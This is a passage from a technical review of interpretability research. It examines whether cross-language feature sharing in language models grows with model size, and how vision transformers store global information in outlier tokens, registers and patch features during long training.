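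Jermyn and Gurnee tested whether length alone explains the overlap by comparing the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so length alone would give them the same overlap. The last sentences usually overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds a richer representation as it processes more text, which makes translations more alike and unrelated texts less alike.

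Their result complicates comparisons between models of different sizes, though they made none themselves. If a larger model needs less text to identify a paragraph's topic, its advantage could shrink as paragraphs get longer. A ratio such as "more than twice" would then hold only for the paragraph length at which it was measured.

### Size and generation in open models

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on a public collection of SAEs for the Qwen language models, compares Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters on one concept, toxic language. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples. They scored every latent by the share of toxic examples on which it fired minus the share of clean ones, and listed the ten highest-scoring latents at each layer. They then measured how much the lists for different languages overlapped.

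Two lists that share five latents have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Two lists drawn at random from a dictionary of about 32,000 latents would almost never share any. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and between related languages, and it was somewhat higher in the larger model.

The Qwen team also used the English list to detect toxic text in other languages, flagging any text on which a listed latent fired. This too worked better in the larger model, although Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic remained difficult. The larger model's dictionary was twice as large, which probably doesn't explain its advantage, because a larger dictionary is more likely to split a shared latent into separate ones for each language and so reduce the overlap. The comparison covers only two models and one concept, which is a more serious limitation.

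Newer models can also share more between languages without being larger. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They use "neuron" for a row or column of a weight matrix, and count a neuron as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount for every text in that language. A neuron related to all six of their languages is shared. They call the rest exclusive, although a neuron related to five of the six would also fall into this group. The ratio they track is

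number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

This ratio rose with each generation among models of similar size from the same series, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. It also correlated with the models' scores on multilingual tests, at 0.92 on average. Since size barely changed within these groups, something else must have caused the increase, perhaps better training data. Anyone comparing a small old model with a large new one could easily mistake this effect for one of size.

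Chen and colleagues also removed the shared neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the Qwen1.5 models and the first Llama, removing shared neurons did about as much damage per neuron as removing exclusive ones. In Qwen2.5, it often did several orders of magnitude more. By this measure, the shared neurons' importance was low in Llama 3.2 1B, medium in Llama 3.2 3B and high in Llama 3.1 8B. The two smaller models are the newer release, so their lower scores can't be due to age. This is the study's best evidence for an effect of size, though it comes from only three models.

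A follow-up experiment gave less support. Chen and colleagues argued that a model with a high score has little left to learn in its shared neurons, so further training should concentrate on the exclusive ones. Training only the exclusive neurons raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on multilingual maths problems by 4.0 points. But it raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average by 4.2 points, more than training the shared neurons did, so the benefit isn't limited to models with a high score.

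*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models retrained with different proportions of English. Shared representations appeared even without a dominant language such as English, so they don't depend on a model routing everything through its strongest language.

### What a small model already shares

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that even a small language model, with 1 billion parameters, does not represent each language separately.

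Serbian has two alphabets, and software can convert text from one to the other letter by letter without loss. Karne used this to change the script of a sentence while keeping its words. The main experiments used 300 sentences and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Karne recorded which SAE latents were active at the final token of each version of a sentence, and averaged the overlap between versions over all layers.

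| Difference between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

At one middle layer, each text activated an average of 22 latents. Two sets of that size share about 12 latents at an overlap of 0.39 and about 5 at 0.13. For comparison, even two English sentences with the same meaning have an overlap of only 0.63.

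Karne repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the same pattern held at all three sizes. The result shows that features shared across languages already exist in a small model, but not that their proportion grows with model size. Every dictionary in the main comparison had 16,384 latents regardless of model size, so the largest model's dictionary may reveal only its broader features.

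Karne also looked at latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning, such as "Olympic athletes". If such a latent were fully abstract, it would also fire on the Serbian versions. At a late layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, these latents did not fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the sentences in Serbian Latin script and 35% of those in Serbian Cyrillic.

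The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between them and Serbian may be exaggerated. But this doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, where the wording and meaning are identical. Karne suggests that latents respond less reliably to forms that are rarer in the training text. A feature can therefore be abstract across common languages but less reliable for rare ones, much as larger encoders add rare features after common ones. The miss rates had the same order in the two smaller models, so greater size hadn't removed this unevenness.

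### Which training passages matter

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) had earlier found indirect signs of abstraction without looking at features at all. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they estimated how an extra copy of one training passage would change a model's answer. For a passage *z*, the influence is approximately

−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L* is the loss on the passage, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. The product −*H*⁻¹∇*L* estimates how the extra passage would move the weights, and multiplying by ∇*f* converts this movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

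"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimates which training passages most influenced the replies of models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages for the smallest model often just shared words with the prompt or answer, while those for the largest tended to be related in theme. One prompt told an AI assistant that it would be shut down, and the passages that most influenced the largest model's reply included science fiction about a machine in a similar position.

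Grosse and colleagues then translated some of their English prompts into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that had most influenced the original answers had almost no influence on the translated answers, but this influence grew with model size.

Shared features would produce this pattern, because a passage that changes a shared feature changes answers in every language that uses it. But the translation test covered only a few prompts. The smallest model may also have been too weak in Korean or Turkish to process the questions correctly, in which case the result reflects its ability in those languages more than how its concepts are organised.

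### Small models that have to share

Dufter and Schütze (2020) found the opposite effect of size. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, they trained small versions of BERT on the English Bible and an artificial second language. They made this language by giving every English token a new number, so it had the same grammar as English but shared no tokens with it. They tested whether the models gave matching words and sentences similar vectors.

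A network 64 dimensions wide aligned two languages better than one 768 dimensions wide. Dufter and Schütze's explanation is that a network with plenty of parameters can model each language separately, while one with too few has to find and reuse structure that the languages share.

The linear model's ranking by utility predicts this kind of forced sharing. Suppose that a common concept makes up 80% of the data and a rare one 20%, each half in English and half in French. Suppose also that 70% of the variance in each concept's representation reflects its meaning and 30% reflects the language. The four directions then have the following utilities:

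| Direction, in order of utility | Utility | Share of kept directions that ignore language |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the common concept | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 1 of 1 |
| Language of the common concept | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1 of 2 |
| Meaning of the rare concept | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 2 of 3 |
| Language of the rare concept | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 2 of 4 |

An encoder of width 1 learns only a direction shared by English and French, because it has no capacity left to represent which language the text is in. At width 2 it distinguishes English from French for the common concept, so the proportion of shared directions falls. At width 3 it learns the meaning of the rare concept in both languages at once, and the proportion rises. Even in a model this simple, extra capacity can therefore raise or lower the proportion.

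The example assumes that the encoder can already recognise the common meaning in both languages. This was unusually easy in Dufter and Schütze's experiment, because every English token had exactly one counterpart and the two languages had the same word order and grammar. A network could treat them alike once it had matched the vocabularies. Chinese and English don't correspond word for word, so a model has to work out over several layers that two quite different sentences mean the same thing, and a small model may not have the capacity for that.

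The results probably differ mainly because sharing features takes more computation in some cases than in others. A lack of capacity encourages sharing when it takes little computation but can prevent it when it takes a lot, and in that case larger models share more because they have enough capacity to do so. The amount of data also matters, since a wide network trained on one book has far more spare capacity than an equally wide network trained on billions of documents.

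The two studies also measured different things. Dufter and Schütze tested whether whole vectors were close together, while Lindsey and colleagues counted the features that two texts shared. A large model could represent a meaning with the same features in two languages and add others that indicate which language the text is in, which would move the vectors apart.

A direct test would be to train a series of models on the same bilingual text, starting with models far too small for the data. If the explanation above is right, the overlap between English and an artificial copy of it should be high in the smallest models, while the overlap between English and Chinese should start low and rise with size. The proportion of each language would have to stay the same, because Schäfer and colleagues, who also trained small models on English and a copy of it, found that unequal amounts of the two could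 improve performance in both.

### Whether large models come to resemble one another

Olah's conjecture implies that stronger models recover the real concepts behind their data. If so, separately trained models should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world.

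Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by their nearest neighbours. For each item in a collection, they found the ten or so other items that each model represented as most similar to it, then calculated the fraction that the two models had in common. To compare a language model with an image model, they gave the language model captions and the image model the matching pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models.

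The highest agreement was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With about a thousand items and ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity between the models is real, though most of their neighbours still differ.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence, two of which involve size. A larger network can represent more functions, so it is more likely to find a solution close to the best one, which other large networks will also approach. They also expect larger networks to have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. The third reason is that training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions that suit all of them.

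Some of the reported convergence may come from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with a network's width or depth even when the representations are no more alike. CKA, which Vyas and colleagues used to compare networks of different widths, illustrates the problem. Take two layers of width *d* that contain nothing but independent random numbers, and compare them on *n* inputs. The standard version of CKA gives a score of roughly

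*d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,000 inputs, the similarity score is 0.09 for layers of width 100, 0.5 for width 1,000 and 0.8 for width 4,000. A study that kept the number of inputs fixed would therefore find that similarity increases with width, even between networks that had learned nothing.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which activations belong to which input and recalculating the score many times. The shuffled scores show how much similarity to expect by chance at that width, serving the same purpose as the unrelated paragraphs in the translation test. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall similarity disappeared, but the convergence in which items are nearest neighbours remained. These results are still consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which large models increasingly represent the same items as similar but do not converge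 on how similar those items are.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features more directly in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their models included the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They paired latents from two models' SAEs by how closely their activations matched on the same text, then tested whether the paired latents were arranged similarly within each SAE. The arrangements were more alike than those of randomly paired latents, especially in the middle layers.

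That kind of comparison can find features that both models have, but it is poorly suited to finding what the larger model adds. Lan and colleagues filtered out cases where several latents in one model matched the same latent in the other, and a broad latent that splits into specialised ones would produce this pattern. Similarity also doesn't measure how abstract the matched features are, since latents for single words could match just as closely as latents for abstract concepts.

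## How large vision transformers store information about the whole image

An image encoder may have to represent both the details of each part of an image and what the whole image shows. A vision transformer has separate vectors for the parts and the whole, so researchers can test where it stores each kind of information and whether that depends on the model's size.

### Patches and the summary token

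A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A linear layer turns each patch's 588 colour values into a vector, called a token, and most designs add a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The model also has a summary token that doesn't correspond to any patch. All the tokens pass through the same attention and MLP layers, and the summary token's final vector represents the whole image.

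A token can carry local information about its own patch, such as the patch's pixels and position, and global information about the whole image, such as the image's class. Classification needs only global information, but segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, so it needs good local information in every patch token.

In each attention layer, the summary token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens:

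Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The weights *a*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Researchers often plot them as a map of the image areas that the model relies on.

### Tokens that lose their patch

In DINOv2, a family of encoders that Meta trained without labels, attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to outlier tokens, whose final vectors are roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 40 layers, 2.37% of tokens were outliers, or about six in an image of 256 patches. They began to stand out around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had outliers, starting with ViT-Large at about 300 million parameters.

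Outliers mostly occurred in patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as plain background. They were also more common near the border, probably because people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single tokens from the largest model:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | Outlier token | Summary token |
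|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outlier tokens carry less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. They are slightly better than other tokens for classifying ImageNet images but far better for classifying aircraft and cars, where the classes differ in fine details. The global information in outliers therefore includes such details.

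The position score may overstate how much outliers retain, because they favour certain parts of the grid and a probe can exploit this. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the largest DINOv2 model and found a wider gap, with position scores of 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for outliers. The gap on ImageNet was also wider, with 50.0% for ordinary tokens and 68.3% for outliers.

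Darcet and colleagues hypothesise that large models, once sufficiently trained, learn to recognise patches that add little information and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. It isn't obvious why these tokens should lose their local information as a result. A token in the largest DINOv2 model has 1,536 entries, well over twice the number of colour values in its patch, so it seems large enough to hold both kinds of information.

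### Giving the model spare tokens

If a model overwrites patches because it has nowhere else to store global information, giving it spare tokens should prevent this. Darcet and colleagues added up to 16 spare tokens, called registers, which start from learned values instead of image content. The model can use them in every layer and discards them at the end. A single register removed the visible spots. Most of their experiments used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

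Adding registers removed the outliers from the patches in DINOv2, OpenCLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DeiT-III (trained on class labels). In DINOv2-Large, it also raised the segmentation score on ADE20k, a collection of labelled scenes, from 46.6 to 47.9. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area. An algorithm that uses the model's features to locate objects without labels improved far more, from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on one collection, but the same algorithm did slightly worse when registers were added to OpenCLIP.

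The registers took over the outliers' role almost exactly. A probe for aircraft types scored 71.1% on a register, compared with 73.3% on outliers in a model without registers. The probe scored about 15% on ordinary patches in both models, and the positions of these patches were equally easy to predict. Registers thus keep a few patches from becoming outliers and leave the rest largely unchanged.

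Registers may not contain much that the summary token lacks. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added registers to a classifier that already used the summary token and the average of the patch tokens, ImageNet accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points at all three model sizes they tested. However, *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) describes the registers' contents as a valuable addition to the summary token.

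### Memory, bias or a place to put attention

The probes show that outliers carry global information, but they don't explain why the vectors are so long. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes one explanation that doesn't involve memory. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a part of the model with nothing useful to contribute can't assign zero weight everywhere. It can instead put nearly all the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, and producing such extreme weights creates very large activations. If this explanation is right, registers move the outliers without removing the need for them.

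An observation by Darcet and colleagues fits this explanation. In OpenCLIP, the outliers were visible in the vectors that determine the attention weights but not in the vectors *v*ᵢ that the weights average. The model could therefore attend to an outlier without passing on much of its unusual content.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that the huge activations in vision transformers act as constant biases, the same for every image, and extends this to registers. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the vectors of the register with the largest norm have an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, as Lappe and Giese (2025) report in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. Vectors that change so little between images seem poorly suited to storing information about a particular image.

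They point out that a few enormous entries dominate this figure. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a constant part of length *A* and an unrelated, image-specific part of length *B*. The cosine similarity is then about

*A*² / (*A*² + *B*²)

A value of 0.9989 requires *B*, the image-specific part of the register, to be only about 3% as long as *A*. But this register is about ten times as long as any other token, so *B* could still be about a third as long as an ordinary token. The model also rescales the entries before each attention layer, which shrinks the enormous ones. A register can therefore both supply a constant bias and carry information about the image.

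In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found how models create the outliers. In a Base-size OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer had consistently high activations on outlier patches. To test whether such neurons cause the outliers, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron's activation on all other tokens to zero. The outliers moved to the chosen token, and the researchers could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

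The same intervention can move outliers out of the image and into an extra token initialized to zeros, without retraining the model. In DINOv2 Large, this raised the ADE20k score from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a model trained with registers, and left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 86.3%. A probe on the extra token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original outliers. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having outliers somewhere.

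*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies the method to SigLIP2, another encoder trained on images and captions. The outliers in SigLIP2 were more severe, and a second pattern of them appeared after the first correction, so the method needed a second pass.

### Larger models rely less on the final patches

Lappe and Giese compared four DINOv2 models with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, to see where the summary token gets its information in the last attention layer. Patches received most of the attention weight in the two smaller models, but registers received more in the two larger ones.

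They also recalculated the summary token with either the patches or the registers blocked from this layer, and used CKA to compare each result with the normal output. In the smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the larger models, they reproduced it poorly, and a classifier trained on the normal output did badly on the patch-only output. In the largest model, the register-only output was closer to the normal output than the patch-only output was, which is hard to reconcile with registers being only constant biases.

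An attention map without bright spots can be misleading. For one image, the largest model's map had none, but the combined contribution of the patches was almost perpendicular to the layer's full output.

A similar change occurred without registers. A skip connection adds each layer's result to the summary token's previous vector, so the summary can build up gradually. In the three smaller models, the summary changed sharply at the last layer, when it took in the final patch features. In the largest model, it was nearly complete one layer earlier.

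Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have more capacity than their training task requires, and so finish describing the whole image early. The models differ in depth, width and number of attention heads, so comparing them doesn't show which of these matters. The DINOv2 family also includes smaller models that learned from a larger teacher, so its models may differ in more than size.

### Local features during long training

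Removing outliers doesn't guarantee good patch features. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that registers reduce the number of tokens with very large norms but don't fix a separate problem, in which background patches come to represent the foreground object. It attributes this problem to training that supervises only the image as a whole.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a model with 6.7 billion parameters, as deep as the largest DINOv2 but 2.7 times as wide. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising throughout training, but its segmentation score peaked at about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. The same happened, less severely, in a model of the older, smaller design.

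After 200,000 training steps, a patch's token was similar mainly to those of other patches of the same object or surface. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled the tokens of many unrelated patches. Siméoni and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from outliers because these models had registers and the lengths of their patch tokens stayed stable. The patch tokens were becoming more like the summary token. Training combined one objective for the whole image with another for individual patches, and the image-level objective increasingly dominated.

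Their remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches. Let *X*_S be the matrix of patch vectors from the model in training, each scaled to length 1, and let *X*_G be the corresponding matrix from an earlier version of the model whose patch features were still good. The method adds this term to the loss:

‖*X*_S*X*_Sᵀ − *X*_G*X*_Gᵀ‖²

Each entry of the Gram matrix *XX*ᵀ is the cosine similarity between two patches. Suppose an image has two patches of grass and one of a dog, and the similarity between grass and dog has risen from 0.1 in the earlier model to 0.5. The two grass–dog pairs each appear twice in the matrix, so together they add 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 to the loss. Rotating all the patch vectors together changes none of the similarities, so the model can keep revising its features as long as these similarities stay the same.

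Siméoni and colleagues added the term only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The ADE20k score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier model processed the image at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. The models from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked equally well as anchors, but the model from step one million gave worse results because its patch features had already degraded. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the same method with an anchor from step 200,000.

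### Whether size is the cause

Siméoni and colleagues observed the decline in models above 300 million parameters, but small models have it too. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, tracked sixteen methods of training without labels, mostly on ViT-Small and ResNet-50. With every method, segmentation got worse late in training. They also developed a measure that picks a good checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) without using labels. Its choices give a rough idea of how much each network had lost by the end:

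| Training method | Network | Segmentation score, final checkpoint | Segmentation score, chosen earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | ViT-Small | 15.1 | 30.9 |
| DINO | ViT-Small | 36.0 | 40.1 |
| MAE | ViT-Small | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| I-JEPA | ViT-Base | 34.0 | 39.6 |

Overfitting doesn't explain the decline, since a DINO model trained and tested on the same images also lost 4 points. In some methods, the patch features collapsed into fewer dimensions, and in others, the categories became harder to separate. For ViT-Small, the drop ranged from 0.3 to 15.8 points depending on the method, so the training objective matters a lot even when model size is fixed. *CODI* (2026) also reports that Gram anchoring recovers lost segmentation performance in a small DINOv2 model, although its own method does better.

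Long training can therefore degrade local features at any of these sizes. The steeper fall in the 6.7-billion-parameter model suggests that size makes the problem worse, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the benefits of Gram anchoring differ between ViT-Base and ViT-Large and depend on which model is the anchor.

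There is no fixed model size above which outlier tokens appear. Darcet and colleagues saw them in the Base models of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in DeiT-III Small. In OpenCLIP, the Base model's tokens had larger norms than those of the much larger Huge model. Probes on OpenCLIP Base reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet with outliers and 59.2% with ordinary tokens, so its outliers also hold information about the whole image. In the smallest DINOv2 model, the 2% of tokens with the largest norms had almost no such advantage.

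Large size alone isn't enough to produce huge activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* finds them in the Large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP but not of MAE. MAE is trained to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches, which may make the model less likely to discard local information.

Within one design, size can still determine whether outliers appear. In DINOv2, they start at about 300 million parameters. In PVT, a transformer that reduces the resolution of its grid in stages, every model but the smallest, including one with only 25 million parameters, had a distinct group of tokens with very long vectors. But these tokens were worse than ordinary ones for predicting the image's class, so a long vector doesn't always hold information about the whole image. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers at every size, even in a model with 22 million parameters.

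A large enough model can store global information in its patch tokens, but the training objective and the model's design determine how large it must be and whether it does so at all. Training length affects the decline in local features more directly than size does, but long training isn't enough to cause it. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models, with 21 million to 800 million parameters, to imitate their largest one for over a million steps and saw no decline in patch features. The smaller models learned from a fixed teacher whose patch features had already been repaired, whereas the largest model had learned from a running average of its own weights, which could drift along with it.
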